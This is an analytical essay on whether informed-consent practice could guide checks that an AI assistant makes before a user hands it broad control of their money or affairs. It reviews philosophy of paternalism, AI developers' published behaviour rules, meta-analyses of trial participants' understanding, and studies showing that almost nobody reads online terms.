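# What the failures of informed consent imply for AI checks on voluntary delegation

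## What is a voluntariness check, and why would an AI make one?

A voluntariness check is a set of questions that an AI system asks a person before it accepts control of some part of that person's affairs, to find out whether the choice is informed and free. Such a choice is a form of delegation, which here means giving an AI authority to decide or act on one's behalf. Most delegation is harmless and easy to undo, but some is so broad, or so hard to undo, that the person no longer effectively directs the matter and has surrendered control. The obvious model for checking such a choice is informed consent, the permission that doctors and medical researchers seek before they treat people or enrol them in a trial.

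Suppose a woman called Ruth has an AI assistant that can read her email and see her bank accounts. It drafts replies and prepares payments, and she approves each one. One evening she tells it that she has had enough of this and wants it to have standing authority over her money and correspondence. It should pay the bills, move her savings where it thinks best and answer letters in her name, all without asking for her approval. Her son, who set up the assistant, thinks this is a good idea.

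The request is ordinary, since people sign powers of attorney and let investment managers trade without calling them first. The assistant could simply accept, or it could ask Ruth some questions first. It could ask what she thinks it will be able to do tomorrow that it can't do today, and how much it could lose before she noticed. It could ask how she would take the authority back, and what she could still recover if the money were already gone. It could also ask whose idea this was, what would happen if she told her son no, and whether something narrower would do, such as authority over household bills up to a monthly limit.

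The content of Ruth's answers matters more than her willingness to give them. If she replies that the assistant will "take care of the bills", she has described a much smaller power than the one she is giving away, and the assistant needs to correct the misunderstanding. If she describes the power accurately, knows the risks, is under no pressure and still wants to go ahead, the check is over and the assistant accepts the power.

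### The unsafe bridge

Ruth's money is her own, so even asking her a few questions needs some justification. John Stuart Mill gave the classic one in *On Liberty* (1859). In his example, an official sees a man about to cross a bridge that the official knows is unsafe, and there is no time to warn him. Mill held that the official may seize the man and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because liberty means doing what one desires and the man does not desire to fall into the river. But where harm is only possible, Mill thought that only the man can judge whether crossing is worth the risk. Others should then only warn him, unless he is a child, delirious, or too excited or absorbed to reflect.

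Philosophers now call the official's conduct soft paternalism, which means interfering with a choice that mainly concerns the chooser, but only to find out whether the choice is informed and free, or to ensure that it is. Hard paternalism overrides an informed and free choice for the chooser's own good. The official becomes a hard paternalist if he keeps holding the man after the man explains that he knows about the rotten planks.

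Joel Feinberg, an American legal philosopher, developed the bridge example into a theory in *Harm to Self* (1986). He defended soft paternalism, the view that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only when their conduct is substantially nonvoluntary, or when a temporary intervention is necessary to establish whether it is voluntary. The second condition justifies a voluntariness check, because it allows a delay and some questions before anyone knows whether the conduct is voluntary.

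For Feinberg, a perfectly voluntary choice is made by a competent person who is not coerced or more subtly manipulated, is not ignorant or mistaken about what the choice involves, and is not in a temporarily distorting condition such as exhaustion, strong emotion or intoxication. Hardly any real choice meets this standard, and Feinberg did not require it to. Voluntariness comes in degrees, and a choice has to be voluntary *enough* for what is at stake. It must be more voluntary when the conduct is riskier or the harm is harder to reverse. Ruth can hand over the electricity bill while tired and distracted, but handing over her savings, with no further approvals, requires a more voluntary choice.

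Unlike its rivals, soft paternalism depends on its check. A hard paternalist who thinks Ruth's plan is bad for her can refuse it without asking what she understands, and someone opposed to all paternalism can take her at her word. A soft paternalist is committed to stopping only the people who don't know the bridge is unsafe, and so has to be able to identify them. A check that passes nearly everyone protects almost nobody, while one that fails people who understand the risk amounts to hard paternalism.

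Feinberg saw that this becomes awkward in the extreme case of contracts by which people sell themselves into slavery. Mill had refused to recognise such contracts because he held that freedom does not include the freedom to give up freedom. Feinberg looked for a soft paternalist argument for the same result. The stakes are so high, and the evidence about anyone's state of mind so uncertain, that the state might reasonably presume the choice nonvoluntary in every case. That may be right about slavery, but the argument leaves a soft paternalist without a reliable test forbidding what the hard paternalist forbids. How far it applies to Ruth depends on how much she could lose, whether she could get it back, and how good the assistant's test is.

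### Two things called consent

Medicine has had the most practice at building such tests. Writers on medical ethics usually break informed consent into five elements:

- Capacity: the person is able to make this decision, which includes being able to take in the relevant facts and reason about them.
- Disclosure: someone has given the person those facts, whether or not the person took them in.
- Understanding: the person can correctly say what they are agreeing to, as opposed to feeling that they know.
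- Voluntariness: nobody else is controlling the choice, whether by force, threat or manipulation.
- Authorization: the person actually gives permission, and does not merely go along with what is happening.

The fourth element is narrower than Feinberg's notion. Feinberg holds that a choice made in ignorance is not fully voluntary, whereas the medical scheme treats ignorance as a failure of understanding. A voluntariness check, as used here, follows Feinberg and covers both understanding and the fourth element. The questions to Ruth did the same, since some were about what she knew and others were about her son.

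An institution can satisfy all five elements of informed consent without achieving much. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp explained how in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986) by distinguishing two senses of the term. In the first, informed consent is an autonomous authorization, meaning that a person with substantial understanding, and substantially free of control by others, intentionally authorizes someone to do something. In the second, it is any permission that counts as valid under the rules of an institution or legal system.

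Consent can satisfy formal rules without being an informed choice. A patient who signs a surgical form without reading it may meet all the hospital's requirements for consent and still have no idea what the surgeon will do. Conversely, a mature fifteen-year-old may understand an operation thoroughly and freely authorize it, but the law may still treat the permission as void because of their age.

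The gap arises because rules tend to require what is easy to observe. An administrator can verify that a leaflet went out and a signature came back, but nobody can verify understanding by looking at a form. Faden and Beauchamp wanted to judge the rules by the standard of autonomous authorization, but they accepted that workable rules could not simply copy it.

An AI's check could obtain consent in either sense. If the assistant showed Ruth a page about risks and stored the time at which she pressed "I understand", the company behind it would have a record of consent in the second sense. It would be no more certain than before that she had authorized anything in the first sense.

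### Why surrender of control matters

The most obvious reason to care is that Ruth could lose her savings. A larger one is what could happen when millions of people do as she does. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that humanity could lose its influence over its own institutions without any AI seizing power. They say economies, states and cultures serve people tolerably well because people steer them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and because none of them can run without human labour and thought. As AI replaces people in these roles, both kinds of influence weaken. Losses in one area then spread to others, since those who gain economic power can use it to shape policy. Humanity could end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, possibly permanently.

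Ruth's bank account is a small part of this system. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up around 70% of the American economy, and that it keeps production tied to what people want as long as people do the choosing. Once her assistant picks the insurer and the savings account, firms have reason to tailor their offers to the assistant. The paper argues about where incentives lead and doesn't measure a process already under way, and it acknowledges that individual humans still make most economic decisions. But the first step, delegating such choices, is plausible because there is evidence that some users already cede their judgement to chatbots.

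If the argument is sound, the voluntariness check also has a limit, because a million people could each pass it honestly and still together produce a result that none of them chose. Competition makes this worse. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on strict human oversight to lose ground to firms that hand control to AI. A manager who delegates to avoid losing ground is informed and is not controlled by any other person, but has little real alternative.

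In *When Autonomy Breaks*, Krook (2025) raises a related worry, assuming an AI that acts in people's best interests. People hand over one decision after another because the AI decides better, and they gradually lose the skill of deciding. Krook compares the outcome to a conservatorship, a legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for someone who cannot, and holds that no reward could make up for the loss of autonomy.

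That last claim would make Ruth's consent irrelevant, which is hard paternalism or something close to it. Krook supports it by citing slaveholders who defended slavery by saying that the people they enslaved were happy. The comparison is weak here because, unlike enslaved people, Ruth is asking for her condition. The point about lost skills is stronger. After five years, Ruth may still have the right to take back control of her finances but no longer know what accounts she has. A delegation that was easy to undo on the first day can become a surrender of control without her deciding anything new, and a check made only at the start would miss this.

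### What the developers' rules require

OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, each publish a document on how their models should behave. OpenAI's is called the Model Spec. The version of October 27, 2025, since replaced, directly addressed assistants that act for a user (OpenAI, 2025). An assistant with a complex task needed a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy" that settled which sub-goals it might pursue, what costs and other side effects were acceptable, and when it had to pause for approval. Every scope had to include a shutdown timer, after which the assistant would stop until the user confirmed a new scope. Under this rule, Ruth could not have had quite what she wants, but she could have given a broad mandate for a period and then renewed it.

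OpenAI illustrated the rule with a business trip to London. The user tells the assistant to book everything through a saved travel account. Before booking, the assistant lists its understanding of the job, including a hotel near Canary Wharf and a budget of $4,000, and asks whether that is right. This is good practice, and in informed consent terms it is disclosure followed by a request for authorization. A user who skims the list and types "yes" has done all that the procedure requires. The rule includes the phrase "mutually understood," but the example has no step for checking whether the user understood.

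The record OpenAI suggested keeping for each scope has the same gap. It has fields for the permitted tools, the latest time and the maximum cost, along with free text for other details, but no dedicated field for what the user understood. OpenAI did anticipate that confirmation can fail if an assistant asks about trivial matters, because users may start approving everything, a known risk with other permission prompts.

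On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, according to the company's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). These values are aims, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a German trade report, repeats OpenAI's warning that the models people use do not yet fully live up to the Spec.

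In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compares the new text with the old and quotes the passage closest to a voluntariness check. OpenAI wants its model, GPT, to consider how a user might respond to relevant information, overlooked consequences or a chance to think more deliberately. For instance, GPT can point out that a user might regret sending an angry email. But GPT may not treat its prediction of what the user would eventually decide as the user's actual decision. Mowshowitz reads this as an instruction to warn people and then let them be foolish, which is close to what Mill recommended for uncertain dangers.

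Another change bears on Ruth's wish to be left alone. The principle that GPT should control and communicate the side effects of its actions used to be a root rule, which no user can override. Mowshowitz reports that it is now a user-level rule, which a user can explicitly switch off, though he also relays an AI model's interpretation that the change makes little practical difference. "Stop asking me" looks like an attempt to switch it off. A user-level ranking permits that instruction but doesn't establish that the user understands its effect.

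OpenAI has been concerned mainly with emotional reliance. In October 2025 it added a section, described in its *Model Release Notes*, to discourage behaviour that could foster isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant. Ruth's reliance would be more practical.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out the values and behaviour that Anthropic intends for its model, Claude. Under it, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own purview, and should generally favour their autonomy when they want help with a legal activity that endangers only themselves. Reliance on Claude is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. Claude should avoid needless stops during long autonomous tasks, but a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile just before a potentially destructive action.

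Reflective endorsement is a sensible standard, but it is not a check. Claude could correctly predict that Ruth would approve of the arrangement if she thought it through. That prediction would not mean that she had thought it through or authorized it in Faden and Beauchamp's first sense.

The voluntariness check remains a proposal. Both developers want their models to clarify tasks, raise risks and take care over actions that are hard to undo. But neither the rules described here nor the published accounts of OpenAI's latest revision require the model to find out what the user has understood, or whether someone is pressing them, before it accepts control. One of OpenAI's 2025 rules even worked against such a check, because it required the assistant to avoid unnecessary clarifying questions. OpenAI also told the assistant never to refuse a request unless the chain of command, its ranking of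 whose instructions prevail, required it. A developer who wanted the check would have to decide whether making Ruth answer a few questions first counts as refusing her.

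## How much do patients and trial participants understand when they consent?

Doctors and researchers have asked people for informed consent for decades, and other researchers have followed up with many of those people to find out what they understood. Most of this work concerns clinical trials, which are experiments that test treatments on people. Unlike in ordinary care, the researchers usually let chance decide who gets which treatment (this is randomization), so that the groups they compare are alike. They may give some participants a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, and often neither patient nor doctor knows who got which treatment. A patient who misses all this may believe she has left the choice of treatment to her doctor, when she has usually agreed to let chance decide it.

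### What the reviews found

*Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) provides the most useful overall estimate. It combines 103 studies, covering 135 separate groups of participants, to estimate the share who understood each component of consent. It excludes studies that tested better consent procedures and studies of patients with cognitive deficits, so the results describe ordinary consent from people who could in principle follow it. Because results varied considerably between studies, it uses a random-effects model, which assumes that the true rate varies from study to study and estimates its average.

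| What participants understood | Share | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3 |
| They were taking part in research | 74.7% | 68.8–79.8 |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5 |
| The potential benefits | 74.0% | 65.0–81.3 |
| The purpose of the study | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1 |
| The risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4 |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7 |
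| Other treatment was available if they withdrew | 64.1% | 53.7–73.4 |
| The study was comparing treatments | 62.9% | 45.5–77.5 |
| At least one risk, which they could name | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0 |
| Placebo | 53.3% | 38.4–67.6 |
| Randomization | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7 |

About three quarters of participants knew that joining was voluntary and that they could leave. Only about half understood randomization or placebo. Two thirds were counted as understanding the risks, but only slightly more than half could name one.

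Participants with less education were less likely to understand randomization, placebo or their freedom to withdraw, and critically ill patients were less likely to be able to name a risk. In low-income countries, fewer participants understood that they could refuse or leave. Tam and colleagues suggest that some of these patients may not dare to because they fear their doctor's disapproval. If so, patients who say they can't refuse or leave may be describing their situation accurately, even though their answer is counted as wrong.

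Understanding of these points did not improve over 30 years, despite new international guidelines and many attempts to improve consent. Tam and colleagues suggest several possible reasons, including that trials have become more complicated and that their analysis lacked the statistical power to detect a real improvement. The flat trend is therefore weak evidence that efforts to improve consent don't work.

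The averages also hide wide variation. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's stricter review, *The reality of informed consent* (2021), includes only the 14 studies that tested patients with a questionnaire and made the questionnaire available. The share of participants who understood randomization ranged from 10% among rheumatology patients in Argentina to 96% in one group of volunteers for an HIV vaccine trial in the United States. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants understood that taking part was voluntary, compared with 21% of rural participants.

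Pietrzykowski and Smilowska conclude that only a small minority of patients understood randomization, placebo and risks, but their table does not support this for randomization. In most of the studies that tested this understanding, about half the participants or more answered correctly.

Results outside their review vary at least as much. *Assessment of the understanding of informed consent including participants’ experiences* describes an Irish trial on diabetes in pregnancy in which every participant understood randomization and knew that taking part was voluntary. *Compliance with research ethics in epidemiological studies targeted to conflict-affected areas* describes research in a conflict-affected part of Ethiopia, which was a malnutrition survey rather than a clinical trial. Only 26% of participants knew that it was research and 27% knew that they could withdraw, while 75% understood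 the benefits of joining. Participants may well have thought the survey was the first step towards getting food.

A newer meta-analysis, *Participants’ understanding of informed consent in clinical trials* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), searched for studies up to April 2023 and reported much more extreme results than Tam's. It found that 97.5% of participants understood confidentiality, 39.4% understood randomization and only 4.8% understood placebo.

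These overall figures are unreliable, because an average must fall within the range of the groups that go into it. When Wu and colleagues divided their studies by how developed the country was, the shares who understood placebo were 24.9%, 43.4% and 64%, but the overall figure is lower than all three. For confidentiality, the same three groups range from 50.7% to 88.8%, and the overall figure is higher than all of them. The overall figure for voluntariness, 67.3%, looks plausible but is also below all three of its subgroups.

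One possible cause is the weighting. Meta-analysts usually give more weight to more precise results, and a study looks extremely precise when nearly everybody or nearly nobody answers correctly. If they pool raw percentages, a few such studies can dominate the pooled estimate. Whatever the cause, the older estimates are the better guide.

### A misread statistic

Falagas, Korbila and colleagues (2009), in *Informed consent*, collected 23 papers on consent to surgery and 30 on consent to research, and counted how many *studies* showed adequate understanding. For voluntariness, 7 of the 15 studies with relevant data did (47%), as did 7 of 16 for freedom to withdraw and 4 of 8 for randomization. Papers on consent often cite this review, incorrectly, as finding that only about half of participants understand what they agreed to.

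We can infer very little about the share of patients who understand from the share of studies that find adequate understanding. Suppose a study meets the standard if at least 80% of its participants understand, and that 75% understand in each of 15 studies. Then none of the 15 studies meets the standard, even though three-quarters of the participants understood. If the threshold were 70%, all 15 would meet it, with no change in what patients understood.

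All three later teams misread the 2009 review's percentages of studies as percentages of participants. Tam and colleagues cite it for the claim that around 50% of participants understood all components of consent, and then try to explain why their own figure is higher. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska repeat the claim, and Wu and colleagues list the percentages of studies as "understanding rates". The 50% figure therefore appears in three separate reviews because of the same misreading.

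Read correctly, the count is still poor, especially for surgery, where only 6 of 21 studies showed adequate overall understanding. This matters because there is much less research on consent to ordinary treatment than on consent to trials. Pietrzykowski and Smilowska suspect that patients understand even less in ordinary treatment, since researchers explain more carefully. They had no data to test this, but the existing surgical results are weak. *Role of procedure-specific consent forms in clinical practice* includes three comparisons in which patients consented in the standard way before surgeons tried something better. These patients scored 57% and 58% on questions about two knee operations, and 50% on questions about gallbladder and hernia surgery.

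### Feeling informed

People often don't notice the gaps in their understanding, so they don't know to ask about them. Bertoli and colleagues' 2007 study, one of the 14 that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, covered the 105 Argentine rheumatology patients mentioned above. Of these patients, 51.4% rated their knowledge of the trial as high, but only 14.3% scored high on a test, while 58.1% scored in the middle and 27.6% scored low. Most of the patients recalled reading the whole consent form.

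The 51.4% and 14.3% figures don't share a scale, and a lower threshold for a "high" score would have narrowed the gap between them. It is more reliable to compare how much patients thought they knew with whether they understood one specific fact. Only 10% of the patients understood randomization, so if half of them thought they knew a lot about the trial, at least four in ten thought so without knowing how their treatment had been chosen.

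Confidence is some guide to understanding. In *Understanding Informed Consent*, Tănase, Cosoroabă and colleagues (2026) gave 275 Romanian adults an imaginary consent scenario online, followed by eight questions. The participants averaged 6.81 correct answers and rated their own understanding at 4.22 out of 5. The two scores had a correlation of 0.35, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 would mean that the most confident people were always the best informed. Confident people therefore knew more on average, but not reliably enough for confidence to replace a test. The participants were mostly well-educated volunteers with no real procedure ahead of them, and sick people facing a decision may judge their own understanding less accurately.

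People who consent may be especially poor judges of how much they understand. Brandberg, Akre and Bergenmar (2025), in *Knowledge and understanding of information after taking decision to participate or not*, surveyed men with prostate cancer at a Swedish hospital who had recently accepted or declined a place in a Nordic trial of surgery against radiotherapy. Among the 80 who replied, the men who had joined rated their understanding higher on every item, and the difference was statistically significant on four, including which treatments were experimental. But the men who had declined were more likely to answer correctly when asked whether either treatment had already been proved best.

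The sample is small, and the researchers can't say whether feeling well informed led men to join or joining led them to overrate what they knew. In either case, asking people who have just consented whether they understood is a poor test of their understanding.

Many researchers ask patients how well they understood what they agreed to. In *Toward Patient Centricity*, patients in trials for inflammatory bowel disease rated their understanding that they might get a placebo at 97.6 out of 100. In *Broad consent in the emergency department*, 95.1% of patients said they had understood a form covering several uses of their data and samples. When the researchers compared patients' memories with the signed forms, they found mismatch rates between 9.8% and 16.4% for the individual parts, mostly because patients didn't mention something they had agreed to. These rates are modest and perhaps reflect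 only forgetting, but the self-ratings did not reveal the mismatches.

### Therapeutic misconception

A person can answer a question about a study correctly and still misunderstand what they are consenting to. In 1982 the American psychiatrist Paul Appelbaum and his colleagues reported on interviews with psychiatric patients who failed to appreciate the difference between research and treatment. They called this therapeutic misconception, as Henderson, Churchill and colleagues (2007) recount in *Clinical Trials and Medical Care*.

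A man in a trial might know that a computer assigns the treatments, yet say he is on the new drug because his doctor must have thought it would suit him. He hasn't applied the fact to his own case. More disclosure may not help, because he already has the information. *Ethical Development of Artificial Amniotic Sac and Placenta Technology*, which concerns future trials of an artificial womb for very premature babies, describes this misconception as an assumption that persists "despite clear information to the contrary". Families who know how bad the outlook is under existing care would have good reason to hope that the experiment was a treatment.

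*Reducing therapeutic misconception* (Christopher, Appelbaum and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes three forms of the misconception. A participant may believe that the researchers will tailor treatment to her needs, fail to see that the trial's main purpose is to produce knowledge, or expect too much personal benefit because she misunderstands the methods. The paper traces the misconception partly to patients' tendency to think of a trial in terms of their own illness and to interpret each new fact that way.

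In Brandberg and colleagues' survey of men in the Nordic prostate trial, more than 80% knew how randomization worked, and more than 80% knew that the aim was to improve treatment for future patients. But fewer than 40% knew that the treatments were not all standard and that nobody had shown which was best, and only 12% answered correctly about additional risks. Some of these men may have reasoned sensibly from what they knew, since surgery and radiotherapy are both familiar cancer treatments. Still, it's hard to see how someone who fully understood why the trial was being run could think that doctors already knew which treatment was best.

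Estimates of how common the therapeutic misconception is depend on its definition, and Henderson and colleagues complained in 2007 that researchers had not settled on one. Tam and colleagues found that 62.4% of participants were free of it, but they defined it as being unaware that the treatment might not succeed. That definition combines two mistakes that *Therapeutic misunderstandings in modern research* distinguishes, following the bioethicists Horng and Grady. Someone with a therapeutic misconception is wrong about what kind of activity she has joined, while someone with a therapeutic *misestimation* knows that it is research but badly misjudges the odds of benefit or harm.

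Horng and Grady regard the first mistake as always ethically troubling. Whether the second is troubling depends on how large it is and who makes it. Greatly underestimating the chance of nerve damage in the fingertips matters a great deal for a professional violinist, but might matter much less for someone else.

Christopher and colleagues tested whether the misconception could be reduced. They asked 154 patients with conditions such as cancer, diabetes or depression to consider an imaginary trial for their own illness. Half saw a standard consent presentation. The other half first watched a 12-minute slideshow explaining why researchers randomize, limit doses and extra medicines, and hide who is getting which treatment. The slideshow stressed that researchers do this to get valid results, not to improve participants' care.

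Afterwards everyone completed a scale from 10 to 50, where higher scores mean more misconception. The slideshow group averaged 24.9 and the other group 30.9. (The paper's abstract gives 26.4 for the slideshow group, but the main text, the table and the reported six-point difference all fit 24.9.) Changing two or three of the ten answers from wrong to right would lower a score by roughly six points. In the slideshow group 52% were willing to join, compared with 56% in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real drop.

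This is encouraging because it suggests that explaining the reasons behind a procedure can change how people see their own place in it. But the trials were imaginary, people were tested minutes after the lesson, and plenty of misconception remained. Willingness to join also had no visible connection with understanding. People who said they would take part averaged 27.9 on the scale, and those who said they wouldn't averaged 27.8.

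### What the tests measure

Most of these studies test memory. In all but one of the 14 studies that Pietrzykowski and Smilowska reviewed, patients answered without the consent form to refer to. A patient who understood a risk and weighed it sensibly may forget it by the following month and score poorly, even though the consent was informed. Another may score well by remembering the word "randomized" without knowing what it implies.

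The timing of a test also affects how much participants seem to have understood. One team tested participants between two months and five years after they consented, while others tested within the hour. Tam and colleagues found that the later the test, the less likely participants were to name a risk. Late tests can therefore understate what people knew when they signed, but they can also overstate it. In *Understanding trial designs and acceptability of participation in an HIV vaccine trial*, participants at four African sites described a poor grasp of randomization and placebo in their first interviews, but could explain both after repeated information sessions. A good score late in that trial would be weak evidence that participants had understood these concepts when they consented.

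Participants also did worse on several components when they had to answer in their own words than when they could choose from a list. Guessing probably explains part of this. If half of a group know the answer to a true-or-false question and the other half guess, about 75% will get it right. Closed questions can also hide shallow understanding. According to *Trial participants’ self-reported understanding of randomisation phrases in participation information leaflets*, many people grasp randomization through a comparison such as drawing names from a hat, but few fully understand it or know what it is for.

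Researchers have not agreed on a good test of understanding. Faisal, Wade and colleagues (2026) reviewed 148 studies in *Measuring and evaluating participant understanding of consent processes in clinical trials* and found that different teams had measured knowledge, recall, perception and even satisfaction, all as "understanding". Only three measuring tools had strong evidence of being both consistent and valid, and two of those had been validated in limited settings, one mainly among people with low literacy in a single country and the other with actors performing scripted consent conversations. The third requires a researcher to score a recording of the real conversation, which takes 56 minutes.

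Brandberg and colleagues used the most popular tool, the Quality of Informed Consent questionnaire, which takes about seven minutes to complete. The evidence for it was rated weak, mostly because it has had little testing. Its results could still be accurate, but small differences between studies deserve little attention.

Faisal and colleagues also found that only 12 of the 148 studies tested people before they consented, when researchers could still correct a mistake before enrolling them. A voluntariness check would have to work at this stage, where there is the least research.

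### Rarely understood or unevenly understood?

Participants understand the separate facts unevenly, so "rarely understood" is too strong. Most participants in most studies know that they have joined research, that they had a choice and that they can leave. They understand randomization, placebo and specific risks much less well. The share who understand also ranges from almost nobody to everybody across settings, so poor understanding can't be an unavoidable feature of consent.

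But consent covers the whole arrangement, and the reviews are much less informative about how many people understand all of it. If two of Tam's averages, 75.8% for freedom to withdraw and 52.1% for randomization, came from a single group, the share who understood both could be as high as 52%, if everyone who understood randomization also knew they could leave, or as low as 28%, if the two kinds of knowledge overlapped as little as possible. With each further fact, the share can only stay the same or fall. For the full list in the table, it could be half of the participants or almost none of them. Complete understanding may well be rare, even though at least half of the participants know each individual fact.

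## Do people read what they agree to online?

People who join a clinical trial usually have someone to explain it to them. Online, companies mostly rely on the clickwrap, an agreement that people accept by clicking a button or ticking a box, usually without opening the terms. Ruth's son almost certainly accepted one when he set up her assistant. Some sites instead use a browsewrap, which is a link to the terms somewhere on the site, and treat anyone who buys something as having agreed.

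### The duty to read

American courts generally hold people to contracts they accepted without reading. Under a doctrine called the duty to read, courts presume that anyone who accepts a contract has read it. The presumption covers even people who cannot read, because they could have asked someone to explain the terms, as Ben-Shahar (2008) recounts in *The Myth of the “Opportunity to Read” in Contract Law*. Courts know the presumption is usually false, but they use it to make customers responsible for finding out the terms.

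Courts can still refuse to enforce a term that is outrageously one-sided, and a seller can't use the fine print to take back an express promise. In insurance cases, courts sometimes give policyholders the cover they could reasonably have expected, whatever the policy's wording. But according to *Blind Consent?* (Plaut and Bartlett, 2011), customers rarely get a term struck out as too one-sided.

Reformers who find the duty to read too harsh often propose giving customers a better opportunity to read. Companies would have to show the terms before taking payment, and customers who ignored them would then have chosen to accept whatever they contained. Ben-Shahar thinks this is useless, because hardly anyone would read the terms, and possibly harmful, because a court that believes customers had their chance has less reason to protect them in other ways.

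Some defenders of the present rules admit that a click means little. *ALI's Proposed Restatement of Consumer Contracts*, a critical post on a consumer law blog, quotes the drafters of a proposed summary of American consumer contract law. In their view, the customer is saying at most "I know I am agreeing to something, but I don't know to what", and is trusting the law to block anything really bad. This is consent in Faden and Beauchamp's second sense, permission that counts as valid under the rules, but it hardly qualifies as consent in their first sense.

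### Watching real shoppers

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2014) provides the best evidence on whether people read terms online. It tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those who did read only a small part of it. Surveys are a poor way to measure this because many people feel they ought to read terms, and so may say they do.

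The data came from American households that had let a research company record every web page they visited and how long they stayed. *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009), the working paper that preceded the article, separates shoppers from people who had come for a software update or an instruction manual, mainly by how many pages they viewed and whether they started to check out. It generously counts anyone who spent at least one second on a licence page as having read it. The median visit to a retailer's licence lasted 29 seconds. The average licence was 2,277 words long, which takes about nine minutes to read at 250 words a minute.

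The records date from January 2007 and cover only software. They also would not show whether a customer already knew the terms from an earlier purchase. A more serious gap is that the working paper left out sellers that made customers click "I agree", so people may have ignored the licences because nothing had drawn their attention to them.

*Will Increased Disclosure Help?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2011) tested this possibility by adding 25 sellers that used clickwraps, for a total of 81 sellers and 47,399 households. Three of the 25 displayed the licence in a box on the page, and the other 22 put a link to it beside the "I agree" button. Shoppers who had started to check out at those 22 could hardly avoid knowing there was a licence, yet they opened it in only 2 of 381 visits.

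*Divulgación como Mecanismo para prevenir la Falla de Mercado* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2017), the Spanish translation of a related article, gives a fuller breakdown. It covers visits in which the shopper viewed at least five pages and sorts them by how hard the licence was to reach.

| Where the seller put the licence | Shopping visits | Visits that opened it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link beside a compulsory "I agree" button | 4,513 | 7 | 0.16% |
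| One click from the path to purchase | 8,110 | 23 | 0.28% |
| Two clicks away | 9,185 | 1 | 0.01% |
| Three clicks away | 49,079 | 13 | 0.03% |
| Four or more clicks away | 1,395 | 0 | 0% |

People were less likely to open a licence when it was hidden, but even when it was easy to find, far fewer than 1% opened it. Marotta-Wurgler averaged across six ways of counting shoppers and estimated that a clickwrap raised readership by 0.36 percentage points over a browsewrap, or about one extra reader for every 278 shoppers. More than half of that average comes from a single comparison, in which three of 205 buyers opened the licence.

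The few shoppers who chose to open a licence seem not to have acted on what they read. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter?* (Marotta-Wurgler, 2012) found that they were just as likely to buy the software when its terms were one-sided. This result is less certain than the low reading rate, because shoppers chose to open a licence in only a few dozen visits, and a real effect on purchases could easily go undetected in so small a sample.

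### The kidney clause

In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet*, Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2018) invited 543 undergraduates to join NameDrop, a social network that did not exist. The students could open the privacy policy or skip it with a "quick join" button, and 74% skipped it. Everyone then had to go through a page of terms that should have taken at least 15 minutes to read. They spent an average of 51 seconds on the page, and 93% accepted the terms. These allowed NameDrop to pass users' data to employers and the US National Security Agency, and required users to hand over their first-born child as payment. Nearly all the students (98%) missed these clauses.

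*Older Adults and “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2022) reports a repeat of the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 and over, an age group that expresses considerable concern about online privacy in surveys. This time, the terms required users to give up a kidney instead of their first-born child, within six months and at their own expense. Of these participants, 77.6% skipped the privacy policy, and half spent less than 32 seconds on the terms. In all, 83.4% accepted the terms, including the kidney clause.

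Only four of the 500 mentioned the organ clause when the researchers asked whether they had any concerns, and the paper concludes that the other 496 probably didn't notice it. That goes a little too far, because some may have seen the clause, taken it for a joke and said nothing. Another 83 people rejected the terms, and a few of them may have done so because of the clause without mentioning it. But most probably didn't reject the terms because they had read them carefully, since they spent no longer on the page than those who accepted. Among the students, however, those who declined had spent 90 seconds longer on the terms than those who accepted.

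A mock service also gives people little reason to be careful. The older participants believed they were helping to evaluate a site before its launch, and the researchers had told them their accounts could be deleted afterwards. No court would enforce a clause requiring users to give a social network a kidney, so even someone who read it could safely ignore it. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about how people respond to harsh terms they have noticed.

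The NameDrop studies are better evidence about whether people open a policy at all, though the artificial setting probably made them more likely to. Around a quarter of participants in each study opened NameDrop's privacy policy, compared with one or two in 1,000 of the real software shoppers. One likely reason is that the older participants had to choose between a button to sign up and a button to read the policy. Real sites seldom give the two options equal prominence.

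The older adults also overestimated how much they read. They reported spending more than 16 minutes on the privacy policies of Facebook and Instagram when they joined, but those who opened NameDrop's 7,727-word policy spent a median of 24 seconds on it. If an AI asked users "Have you read the terms?", a yes would be very weak evidence that they had.

### Why not reading can make sense

Anyone who read everything they agreed to online would have little time for anything else, so laziness alone doesn't explain why people skip the terms, though some of the older adults did describe themselves as lazy. *Unpacking “the Biggest Lie on the Internet”* (Obar, 2022) measured the terms and privacy policies of 70 digital services. Reading both would take an hour or more for 57 of the services, and at least two hours for 34. The policies of TELUS, a Canadian telecoms company, came to 123,049 words, or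 10.2 hours of reading.

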